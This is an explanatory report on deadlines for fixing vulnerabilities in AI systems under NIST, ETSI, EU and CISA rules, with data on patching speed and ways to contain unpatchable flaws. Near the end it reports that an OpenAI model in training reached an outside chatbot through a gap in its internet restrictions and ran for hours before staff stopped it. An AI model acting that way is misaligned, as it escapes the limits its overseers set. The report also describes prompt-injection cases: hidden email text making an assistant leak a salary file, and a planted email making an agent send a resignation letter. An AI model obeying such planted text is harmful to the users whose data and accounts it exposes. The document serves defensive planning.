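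| Task | Proposed priority | Guidance specific to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Identify, validate and record vulnerabilities | 1 | Track new classes, such as inputs designed to mislead a model |
| Estimate likelihood and impact | 1 | Consider data poisoning, data leakage and other new routes |
| Use those estimates to set priorities | 3 | "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" |
| Choose, plan and track responses | 3 | The same |
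| Receive and respond to outside reports | 3 | The same |
| Maintain, replace and remove software | 3 | The same, plus general advice to patch AI libraries regularly |
| Keep the system resilient | 2 | A replacement model may be hard to produce |

Under the draft, organisations therefore look for AI vulnerabilities as a new kind of flaw but rank and respond to them using standard practices. This is defensible, because standard practice at its most general means weighing likelihood against impact, which works for a prompt injection as well as for a missing login check. But CVSS ignores how often an attack succeeds, and EPSS covers only flaws with a CVE identifier, so a team that follows "standard practices" literally will have poor figures for the flaws it starts recording under the draft.

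According to the draft, new jailbreaks and prompt injections are more likely to appear first in AI research publications than in the usual sources of security intelligence. Knowing this would help teams estimate likelihood, because a team that watches only the CVE list and the KEV catalogue could keep rating an attack as unlikely after researchers had published working examples.

### The blanks in RA-5 and SI-2

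NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the current revision of SP 800-53, leaves blanks in many of its controls. Each organisation fills in the blanks with its own values, and an assessor then checks whether it does what the completed controls require. Two controls cover how quickly an organisation must act on a flaw.

RA-5 covers finding vulnerabilities and responding to them. STIG Viewer's *RA-5 Vulnerability Scanning* gives the wording of an earlier revision, under which the organisation remediates "legitimate vulnerabilities" within response times it sets, according to its own risk assessment. The current revision still lets the organisation set those times. The older guidance suggests tools that identify flaws by CVE and measure their impact by CVSS. It also lists red-team exercises as a source of vulnerabilities to scan for, which could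 include findings about a model's behaviour.

SI-2 covers the correction of flaws. Open Security Architecture's *SI-02 Flaw Remediation* reproduces the current text, which requires an organisation to test software and firmware updates before installing them. The organisation must also set a deadline, counted from an update's release, for installing security-relevant updates, and must meet it.

The two blanks have different effects when a flaw has no patch. Suppose the company writes "30 days" in both, and a tester shows that hidden text in an email makes the assistant forward a salary file.

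- Under RA-5, the finding is a legitimate vulnerability, so the company has 30 days to remediate it. If remediation means removing the flaw, the company will probably fail. If it includes blocking outside addresses, the company could finish in an afternoon.
- Under SI-2, the company must still correct the flaw, but the 30 days for updates never start, because no supplier has released one.

If the supplier later offers a new version of the model that resists more of these emails, the company has to decide whether that version is a "security-relevant software update", which is subject to the SI-2 deadline, or a change of product, which leaves the company free to stay on the old version. The control's wording does not settle the question, and an organisation that uses hosted models would do well to record its answer before an assessment.

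Neither control offers a default. According to guidance for US defence contractors, reproduced in Truyo's *SI.L1-3.14.1*, the period for updates may vary with the severity of the flaw, and some fixes need more testing than others. A company can therefore write several periods in the blank, such as three days for critical flaws on exposed machines and 60 days for minor ones elsewhere.

BOD 26-04 now overrides any longer response time that a federal agency has chosen for the CVEs the directive covers. Agencies can still set their own response times mainly for flaws that have no CVE, including many model-level flaws.

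NIST last changed the catalogue in August 2025. It added a control enhancement on root-cause analysis to SI-2 and revised the accompanying discussion, but did not change the requirements in SI-2 and RA-5. MeriTalk reported NIST's explanation that releasing a patch quickly gives attackers less time, but a less-tested patch is more likely to disrupt the organisation that installs it.

### What the AI overlays fill in

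An overlay can supply values for the blanks, so it could set a response time for AI systems. In January 2026, NIST published the annotated outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. Its two examples are a system that predicts when machinery will fail and one that screens job applicants' CVs. The outline assumes that the organisation already has the controls in SP 800-53's baseline for moderate-impact systems, and adds guidance where AI makes a difference.

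RA-5 is one of the controls it adjusts, and the only one in the outline's sample table for which it proposes a value. The value concerns how often to scan:

1. when the system goes into use
2. after significant changes to the model or to the pipeline that feeds it
3. at intervals that the organisation defines from its risk assessment.

The first two are useful because they tie scanning to events that can change a model's behaviour. The third is another blank, and the outline still lets the organisation choose the response time in RA-5.

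SI-2 is not among the controls worked out in the outline or the several dozen others that NIST proposes to include. An organisation with the moderate baseline would already have SI-2 in place, with whatever period it had chosen for ordinary updates. That does not fully explain the omission, since RA-5 is in the same baseline and NIST adjusted it anyway. NIST described its list as incomplete and asked for suggestions, so it could still add SI-2.

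Several of the other entries concern model-level flaws but set no deadline. Developers would track vulnerabilities in the model, its datasets and the tools. Monitoring would look for attempts to poison or evade the model, and staff would receive alerts according to priorities and thresholds that the organisation defines. Models would not go into use until they met quality metrics, also defined by the organisation, which may include resilience against known types of attack. This last entry could partly serve as a deadline, because a developer that must pass a test before release has a reason to deal with a flaw by then. But it has no effect on flaws discovered after release.

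None of this yet covers the company assistant, which uses generative AI and acts through tools. NIST plans separate volumes for generative AI, agents and developers. It had planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes (an overview and the overlay for predictive AI) by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June. In October, its project page still had only the January outline. NIST expects to complete the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

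The Cyber AI Profile is at a similar stage. NIST held three working sessions on it in April and May 2026 and lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". Either project could still add response times, but anyone drafting a policy now has to work without them.

### Flaws that the developer cannot resolve

The ETSI standard is most specific about what to do when a patch isn't possible. Developers must provide security updates "where possible", and must have mechanisms and contingency plans for when they cannot. If a developer identifies a threat that it cannot resolve, it must tell system operators so that they can include it in their own threat models. The operators must then tell their users. The message should describe the risk, its possible effects, and how the recipient can address or monitor it.

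If the supplier knows that the assistant's model follows hidden instructions in some emails and retraining doesn't fix it, the supplier still has to tell the company, which can then restrict the email tool. The company also has to warn its staff. A CVE record might never have reached the company or its staff, since a weakness shared by many models is hard to catalogue.

However, the duty has no time limit and no threshold for what counts as a threat. A supplier could technically comply with a permanent notice that all language models are open to prompt injection. The notice would be true, but it would not help the company decide whether a newly discovered attack works on its configuration. The standard's call for detailed descriptions and recommended actions should discourage such notices, but it is a recommendation ("should"), not a requirement ("shall").

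Other clauses in the standard may slow repairs. System operators must tell users about an intended model update before making it. Developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. Neither clause has an exception for emergencies. There is a good reason for both, since a retrained model can lose a defence it used to have. A company that replaced its model overnight to stop one attack could leave it open to another. Megas and colleagues note that the effect of changing a model can be difficult or impossible to predict without making the change and testing the result.

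Restoring an older version may not help either. An organisation can usually recover from a failed software update by restoring the previous release, but Megas and colleagues point out that earlier models may share a newly discovered weakness, such as susceptibility to misleading inputs. They say that producing and deploying a resistant model may then be "non-trivial". They also recommend keeping tested backups of models, clean training data and configuration files. These backups are useful against poisoning if they predate it, but much less useful against a weakness that every version has had.

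This is hard to reconcile with the draft's advice to respond to flaws with "standard cybersecurity practices", which mostly assume that a supplier will produce a corrected version. The same draft explains why an AI developer may be unable to do so. It would be more useful if it named the standard practices that still work, such as limiting what an agent can reach. Elsewhere, it does recommend that an agent have only the network access it needs, and that organisations usually restrict, isolate or forbid its ability to run arbitrary code.

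### Reporting periods in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets deadlines for some tasks, but not for repairing vulnerabilities. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, inputs designed to mislead the model, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws". The measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, but the article has no severity scale. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

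Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them, and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models and their physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the authorities "without undue delay".

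The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply, turns that phrase into dates. The period for a first report runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
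| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The provider sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The code sets no deadline for resolving the incident, so a provider could send updates on time for a year without resolving it. Like the first two deadlines in the Cyber Resilience Act, these periods start with harm or an attack, so a prompt injection that a tester finds before anyone exploits it does not trigger any of them.

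The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act has no general deadline for repairs, but in a serious case the Commission could press a provider to act on a single flaw. These powers set no deadline for a company that only runs an assistant on someone else's model, though the company may benefit if its supplier has to act.

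### Why the deadlines are missing

All these AI frameworks rest on older ones. The UK government describes its code as an addendum to its code of practice for software. NIST's profile does not replace existing frameworks, and NIST's overlay builds on a baseline that is already in place. The AI frameworks can therefore reasonably leave the timing of patches to the older ones. This works tolerably well for conventional flaws in AI systems, because the older frameworks include BOD 26-04, FedRAMP's time limits and the 14-day deadline in Cyber Essentials.

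The frameworks often set no specific deadline for fixing a model-level flaw. The overlay points to RA-5, under which an organisation bases its response time on its own risk assessment. The profile points to "standard practices", whose deadlines mostly start when a supplier releases a patch. FedRAMP is the main exception among the general rules because it covers flaws without a CVE and accepts a reduction in harm as progress, but it applies only to certified cloud services.

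ETSI also wrote one set of requirements for everyone from an individual who adapts an open model to the largest developers, and a deadline that suited both would have been hard to find. When the UK government consulted on its code, respondents asked for more detail on how to put it into practice, according to its *Government response on cyber security for AI*. Some also doubted that the market could supply the necessary skills. In response, the government changed the code and added a separate implementation guide, but the final code still contains no time limits.

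### Whether to leave deadlines open

One reason for flexibility is that AI systems differ so much. In NIST's two examples for predictive AI, a manipulated sensor reading might cause an unnecessary repair, and a manipulated CV might get an unqualified applicant an interview. Manipulating a model that controlled pumps at a water plant could do more harm. A single deadline for fixing "adversarial input" would therefore be too long for the pump system and unnecessarily short for the CV system.

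If nobody can predict how a change to a model will affect the rest of its behaviour, a short deadline also encourages developers to release changes they have not tested. Where no fix exists, developers can only miss the deadline or pretend to have met it. A developer with 14 days to remove a jailbreak could block the exact wording in the report and close the ticket on time, while leaving the model just as vulnerable to a paraphrase.

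By contrast, an open deadline gives an auditor very little to test. The problem is worst with the ETSI standard, which does not even leave a blank for the developer to fill in a deadline. An assessor can usefully check whether the developer has a contingency plan, a published policy for receiving vulnerability reports and a record of the threats it passed on. But a developer that took a year to pass on a threat would not have broken any stated limit, so the assessor would have to argue that the delay was unreasonable.

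SP 800-53 is better in this respect. Once a company has written "30 days", an assessor can count the days, and a company that took 45 has failed its own rule. But the assessor cannot easily object to the number itself, so a company that writes 14 days and one that writes 365 may both pass. The requirement to base response times on an assessment of risk gives the assessor some grounds to object, since a year for a critical flaw on a public service would be hard to justify. Even then, much depends on the assessor's confidence.

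Vagueness can also hurt the organisations it seems to favour. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could come to use NIST's profile as a de facto benchmark for diligence. If so, a company that suffered a leak might have to show in court that it had followed "standard cybersecurity practices" for a flaw that has no standard practice. With a stated limit, even a demanding one, the company would at least have known beforehand what was enough.

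The case for flexibility is strong for removing a model-level flaw but much weaker for other responses to it. A supplier can tell its customers about an attack without a patch, and a company can assess a report or disconnect a tool without one. The reporting periods in the EU code show that fixed deadlines are workable even when nobody knows how long the repair will take. ETSI could set a deadline in days for its existing duty to pass on unresolved threats without requiring anything technically impossible.

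NIST could do something similar in its overlays by splitting the response time in RA-5 into separate periods for assessing a flaw, reducing the harm it can do, and removing it where possible. Organisations can already set all three periods themselves, because RA-5 leaves the response time blank for them to fill in. An assessor would still need an external benchmark to judge whether the chosen periods were too long. For model-level flaws, FedRAMP's limits are probably the closest available, though FedRAMP designed them for cloud services in general and not for AI.

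## Whether short deadlines can be met, and whether they help

A deadline reduces harm only if teams can meet it and the repair comes before the attack. Most of the measurements cover 2025, before AI tools began finding very large numbers of flaws.

### How soon attacks begin

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Mandiant estimates that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability was −7 days. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives earlier figures of 63 days for 2018 and −1 day for 2024.

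The mean can be negative because the count starts when the supplier releases a patch. Attackers who discover a flaw first can use it before that day, and security staff then call it a zero-day. Suppose attackers first use five flaws 60 days before the patch, 10 days before it, and 5, 10 and 20 days after it:

*(−60 − 10 + 5 + 10 + 20) / 5 = −7*

The mean is −7 days, but three of the five attacks came after the patch, and the median is 5 days after it. An organisation that always patched on day 3 would have avoided all three, while one that always patched on day 14 would have avoided only the last. No patching deadline would have stopped the two attacks that came before the patch, which is one reason to look for intruders as well as patch.

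Mandiant's real figure may reflect a similar mix. The three flaws that attackers used most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were all zero-days in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. At least two groups exploited the Microsoft flaw before a patch existed, but three more did so afterwards, so prompt patching was still worthwhile.

Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* shows how far a mean and a median can differ. The median time before a flaw entered the KEV catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5, while the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. These figures depend on how quickly CISA lists flaws as well as on how quickly attackers exploit them.

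### How soon organisations repair

Verizon's annual breach report covers the year to October 2025 and more than 13,000 organisations. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, organisations fixed vulnerabilities more slowly while attackers relied on them more. In 31% of breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20%. Verizon (2026) adds that this method overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years.

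The first three rows below are Verizon's figures. The last is from *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), which describes data that the security firm Qualys contributed to Verizon's report.

| KEV flaws | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median number per organisation | 11 | 16 |
| Instances still open 28 days after listing | 27% | 35% |

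Abbasi also reports a median of only 9 days from detection to repair, unchanged from earlier years. The two medians probably differ because Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately, while Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only when an organisation has dealt with it everywhere. A company might patch most of its laptops within 9 days but take 43 to patch the last one, and an attacker may need only one unpatched laptop.

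Abbasi attributes the decline to volume. Qualys's customers closed more instances than ever in 2025, but the number of instances linked to KEV flaws rose by 78% in a year, to 527 million. Some of that increase may come from Qualys gaining customers, which would not add to any one organisation's work, and Verizon's count per organisation rose by 45%. Abbasi concludes that extra staff, tools or process cannot close the gap and that organisations need automatic repair, an approach Qualys promotes. The data show that repair has not kept pace, but they do not include a test of automatic repair.

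### What Mythos Preview found

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave large technology companies and others access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased AI model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws (Anthropic, 2026). By 22 May, about 50 partners had used it to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

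Anthropic itself also searched open-source software and publishes a running count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May totals for reports and patches. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

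Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The comparison is rough because the later totals include more findings from other Claude models. The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

Many findings are still waiting to be reported to maintainers. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 of them (94%), but only 1,862 reviewed findings had gone to maintainers. Anthropic sent another 3,225 without independent review, in some cases because maintainers asked for unfiltered findings. The company says human review limits how fast it can report.

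In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low because many reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and volunteers were already overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also said that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only flaws already patched, it leaves out flaws that are taking longer to fix.

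Outside critics doubt parts of this record. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic withheld too much detail for anyone to check its claims. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 patched flaws in Anthropic's September headline count but only 202 in its detailed ledger. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. This gap is compatible with the confirmation rate, since a flaw can be real but minor. But a company that set deadlines by Claude's ratings instead of the maintainers' would treat nearly twice as many of these flaws as urgent.

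### AI-assisted repair

AI also helps people write fixes. In May, Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security tool had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using another model, Claude Opus 4.7. That is about 700 a week, compared with 23 a week for the open-source findings. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a coordinated disclosure process. Mozilla was in a similar position to those companies when it shipped 271 fixes in a single Firefox release, because it controls both the code and the release.

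These figures don't measure how quickly users installed the fixes. But one update can contain hundreds of fixes, as Firefox's did with 271, so the work of installing patches grows more slowly than the number of flaws. The work is greater for a company that has to patch flaws across hundreds of products, each with its own tests and restarts.

### When a backlog grows without limit

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models repair as a queue. In simplified form:

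*a = θ × k × d*

*weekly growth in backlog = a − μ, when a is greater than μ*

Here *d* is the number of findings per week before AI tools, *k* is how many times faster those tools make discovery, and *θ* is the share of findings that need action. Their product, *a*, is the number of actionable findings per week, and *μ* is the number the team can fix per week. The backlog grows while *a* is greater than *μ*, so the highest *k* the team can keep up with is *μ / (θ × d)*.

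Suppose a team receives 100 findings a week, 20% of which need action, and can fix 30 a week. It can keep up with as many as 1.5 times the current number of findings (30/20). A new scanning tool then quadruples the number of findings.

| Per week | Before | Four times the findings | With 60% deferred | Deferral and 10% more capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 100 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Need action | 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
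| Wait for the next upgrade | 0 | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| Need their own fix | 20 | 80 | 32 | 32 |
| Repair capacity | 30 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| Growth in backlog | 0 | 50 | 2 | 0 |

If nothing changes, the team has 500 overdue flaws after ten weeks. If it fixes them in order of arrival, a new flaw waits nearly 17 weeks. The team could solve the problem by raising its capacity from 30 to more than 80 fixes a week, but sorting the flaws takes far fewer resources. Deferral works only if the upgrade happens and removes most of the waiting flaws at once.

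Faghani's full model also includes the pool of flaws that nobody has found yet. Once fast discovery drains this pool, teams can find flaws only as quickly as programmers add them, whatever the value of *k*. The surge may therefore be temporary. But a team that falls behind by 50 flaws a week for two years still has 5,200 to fix, even if discovery then slows.

A team with a growing backlog can still meet a short deadline for its most urgent flaws, provided it recognises them on arrival. Faghani assumes that this gets harder under overload:

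*Q = 1 / (1 + γ × (L − 1)), when L is greater than 1*

*Q* is the quality of sorting, *L* is the number of actionable findings divided by the number the team can assess, and *γ* sets how much overload reduces sorting quality. If 80 actionable findings arrive, the team can assess 40 and *γ* is 1, quality falls to a half and the team's modelled exposure to attack doubles. *L* excludes the 320 findings that need no action, although real teams also have to rule those out. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of reporting programmes at cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, and at the bug-bounty company HackerOne to this kind of overload.

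Faghani also simulated 260 connected systems with vulnerability discovery running eight times faster. The risk score was 0.66 with doubled repair capacity, 0.83 with connections between systems weakened by 60%, and 0.62 with both changes. These results fit poorly with the paper's claim that dividing a network can reduce the spread of an attack more than faster repair can. All the inputs were invented, so the simulation shows how the mechanisms interact but does not measure the benefit of any real deadline.

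### The case for three days

CISA set its three-day tier for flaws that attackers can use quickly and on a large scale. In *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, Satter (2026) reported for Reuters that Chris Butera, the acting head of CISA's cybersecurity division, argued that defenders cannot take weeks over systems that attackers can exploit automatically and in bulk. Two of the five invented attacks above illustrate this reasoning because they fall between day 3 and day 14.

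CISA responds to the problem of capacity with figures from a large agency it studied, where 1% of vulnerabilities fell in the three-day tier and 60% could be deferred. AFCEA, an association for defence and technology professionals, gives the second figure as "more than 60%". An agency with 20,000 open vulnerabilities and the same proportions would have to fix 200 in three days and could defer 12,000. According to CyberScoop, Butera told reporters that deferral should free time for the urgent work and that CISA had discussed the deadlines with a few agencies beforehand.

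Deferral saves hours of work, but it doesn't ensure that staff are available to meet a three-day deadline. If CISA lists a flaw on a Friday, the agency still needs a test system, a manager to approve the change and an engineer on Sunday. The 1% is manageable only if the agency uses the saved hours to arrange weekend cover and speed up approval.

The proportions may also change, since they come from one agency and a newly listed flaw in a common product can put hundreds of machines in the top tier at once. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA and now leads research at runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent.

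### The case against

Beardsley's main objection comes from experience. According to Smith (2026), in *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Push Federal Agencies Toward Faster Vulnerability Patching*, agencies did better with slightly longer deadlines, because very short ones can overwhelm IT teams and make them worse at setting priorities. Smith gives no figures. CISA could check the claim by taking earlier KEV entries with three-day deadlines and similar ones with two-week deadlines, and comparing how many machines agencies had patched by day 3 and day 14.

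In runZero's interview *From two weeks to three days*, Beardsley also warned that very short deadlines could make KEV listings less useful as a signal of urgency. If half of all listings have a three-day deadline, a team can no longer tell which to fix first. BOD 26-04 partly addresses this objection by reserving that deadline for certain combinations of facts, but only if those combinations remain rare.

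Ryan Dewhurst of KEVIntel called a three-day deadline ambitious in Help Net Security's *200 new CVEs a day*, because organisations can take a long time to find out which equipment they have and who owns it. A company can compile an accurate inventory before any flaw appears, so that it can start patching immediately and doesn't risk spending the three days searching for equipment.

Neither critic simply wants to keep the old deadlines. In runZero's analysis of the directive, Beardsley called a three-day turnaround across the government Herculean but wrote that AI-driven threats make it necessary. He also thinks the pressure may lead agencies to improve staffing and automation. The disagreement is largely about whether agencies can make those improvements before the deadlines overload them.

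Patching quickly also raises the risk of an outage from a faulty patch. Suppose another 11 days of testing reduces that risk from 5% to 1%. If a public server has a 10% chance of a break-in during that time, waiting is worthwhile only if an outage would do more than two and a half times as much harm as a break-in. On an internal server with a 0.1% chance, waiting is worthwhile if an outage would do more than a fortieth as much harm. A team can therefore have good reason to install the same patch sooner on the public server than on the internal one. It can also install the patch on a few servers, watch them for several hours and then continue, which catches many failures without taking the full 11 days.

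### Whether deadlines change behaviour

The most relevant study, by the security-ratings company Bitsight (2024), examined how organisations responded to the KEV catalogue under the earlier directive. The Record reports that they took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw, 3.5 times faster than for other flaws, which implies about 600 days for the others.

Listing may not cause the whole difference, because attackers have already used the listed flaws and organisations would probably fix them sooner anyway. The difference also varied with severity. According to Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?*, organisations fixed critical flaws 2.6 times faster if they were in the catalogue, but there was almost no difference for medium-severity ones.

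Comparing agencies with other organisations gives better evidence about deadlines, because both groups see the same list and dates but only agencies have to comply. SC Media reports that agencies were 63% more likely to fix a flaw on time, and that 40% of other organisations met the dates. If the 63% is relative to that 40%, about 65% of agencies met them. Agencies differ from private companies in other ways, including CISA's scans and reporting rules, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that binding dates speed up repair, and that about a third of agencies missed dates that mostly allowed two weeks or more.

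Bitsight did not compare three-day deadlines with 14-day ones, or measure whether faster repair led to fewer break-ins. BOD 26-04's deadlines have not yet taken effect, so there are no results from them. On present evidence, a short deadline is justified for exposed flaws that attackers already use or can easily automate attacks on, but there is little support for applying one to every flaw rated critical.

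### What differs for AI operators

An AI developer may train a model for weeks on thousands of accelerators, the chips that do the calculations. Patching the operating system or a chip's driver usually means restarting the machine, and losing one machine can halt the whole job. Training software therefore saves its progress regularly, and engineers can stop the job after a save, install the patch and resume from that point.

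Suppose a 60-day training run uses 10,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each, or $20,000 an hour in total. A planned six-hour stop costs $120,000 in idle time, about 0.4% of the run's $28.8 million total. That is a weak reason to leave a dangerous flaw open until the run ends. Stopping every week for minor flaws would cost nearly $1 million, so an operator gains a lot from separating minor flaws from dangerous ones accurately. The operator should also test a new driver or library on a small job first, since a change that slows training or alters its results could cost more than the stop.

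Clusters shared by several teams or customers are different because a user who may run jobs is already inside the network, and only software barriers separate that user's work from everyone else's. Anthropic's list of published findings includes flaws in three such barriers: runc, which starts isolated programs called containers; Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines; and the Linux kernel. An attacker might use such a flaw to move from a rented job to another customer's model weights. BOD 26-04 would allow 60 days or longer to fix the flaw if it is not in the KEV catalogue and the machines are not publicly exposed, but an operator that rents to strangers should treat its machines as exposed.

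The operator can patch a shared cluster in batches by sending no new jobs to some machines, waiting for their current jobs to finish, and then restarting the machines. If jobs last at most 12 hours and there are four batches, this takes about two days plus the time for restarts. A single six-week job makes a three-day deadline impossible unless the operator can interrupt it, so the terms of use should include the right to interrupt jobs before an emergency occurs.

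AI teams also depend on open-source tools that change quickly. If the maintainers fix a flaw only in the newest version, a team several versions behind must adopt and test every other change made since, all within the deadline. Small, regular upgrades make an urgent one much easier. But they don't help if overloaded maintainers haven't written a fix, and the team may still have nothing to install on the third day. It then has to switch off the affected feature or isolate the tool, much as it would for a flaw in the model itself.

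## Containing flaws that have no patch

When a flaw has no patch, a team can still limit the harm an attack would do. For the prompt injection in the company assistant, this is the only way to meet a deadline, because neither the company nor the model's supplier knows how to remove the flaw. The deadline then has to apply to work the team controls: assessing the finding, limiting the harm, testing whether those limits hold and reviewing the flaw later.

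FedRAMP's limits already work roughly this way, since a provider can meet them by reducing the harm a flaw could do. In the two strictest classes, C and D, the provider should also treat a flaw rated N4 or N5 as a reportable incident if it is likely exploitable and reachable from the internet, until the provider brings the rating down to N3.

Under one FedRAMP note, a flaw no longer counts as internet-reachable once the provider filters out the harmful data before it arrives, and the provider then gets more time. This is reasonable for SQL injection but risky for AI systems, because filters for prompt injection miss some attacks. A provider shouldn't claim the extra time for a filter alone.

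### Actions from fastest to slowest

The times below are estimates for a company that runs its own assistant on a rented model. A team should replace them with times it has measured in a rehearsal.

| Action | Time needed | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | Seconds to minutes | Everything the assistant could still reach | All its work stops |
| Withdraw a tool or permission | Minutes to hours | Whatever the tool could read or change | Users lose a function |
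| Change the system prompt | Hours, with testing | Little, against a persistent attacker | Other answers may change |
| Require human approval | Hours to days | Actions a person can check in advance | Staff time and delay |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Days | Secrets with a recognisable form; familiar attacks | Some legitimate work blocked |
| Fine-tune (train the model further on selected examples) | Weeks | Against attacks like those in the examples | Data, computing and a full retest |
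| Redesign the system | Weeks to months | Every route the new design closes | Engineering and lost functions |
| Retrain from the beginning | Months | Against flaws that came from bad training data | The highest of all, with no guarantee |

Stopping the system makes sense when an attack is under way and nobody knows how far it has gone, but keeping it stopped is expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that for two weeks in August, OpenAI halted some training of models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that.

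Withdrawing a tool usually gives the most protection with the fewest drawbacks. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C recommends that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email could not then open salary files or send mail until it started again without that email in its input. The team has to check every way data could leave, because an assistant with no email tool may still be able to send data in a web request, as happened in EchoLeak.

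Adding an instruction to the system prompt is quick, and marking outside text as data can make attacks harder. But the instruction works only if the model follows it, and an attacker might mislead the model.

Human approval works if the approver sees the recipient and the content and has time to read them. If the assistant sends 200 emails a day and each check takes 30 seconds, the approver spends 100 minutes a day checking and will probably start approving emails without reading them. If only ten of those emails go outside the company, checking just those takes five minutes.

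David C warns against input filters that rely on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways. Output filters work better when the secret has an exact form. Ordinary code can search a reply for a known password, but it will have trouble recognising a salary the model has written out in words.

Fine-tuning is mainly the supplier's job. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacking model tried each injection on a simulated copy of the agent and revised the injection based on the copy's reasoning and actions. In one case, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained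 the agent against the new attacks and gave the improved version to all Atlas users. It did not say how long this took, so the example doesn't show what deadline would be realistic.

Retraining from scratch is worth considering after data poisoning if the developer can find and remove the poisoned data. It is a poor fix for prompt injection, because the new model would have the same difficulty separating instructions from data.

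Redesign can do more. For example, one model could read strangers' emails and pass on only a date and a category from a fixed list, while a second model, which never sees the emails, uses the tools. The assistant could then no longer act on anything else in an email. Sinha and colleagues argue that such changes are easier now than they will be later. They compare AI with the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks and is insecure but too widely used to replace. AI systems do not yet depend so heavily on insecure designs.

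### Halting a model in 35 seconds

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI described a central service that can stop any model workload in its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the service halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room stops a research job. Control Room gives each job an identifier when it starts. The job sends this identifier with every request for model output, and the software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue. After a stop order, Control Room refuses every further request. The order can take up to 35 seconds to work because of a cache, a temporary store that helps the system handle the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero. If Control Room itself fails, no research job can get output from a model. OpenAI put the check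 in the software that runs the models because researchers' code changes too often to be a safe place for it.

The 35 seconds start only after a person or monitoring program decides to stop the job. In September, a model in training at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI had expected it to stop automatically, and its failure to do so caused confusion about whether staff should stop it, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

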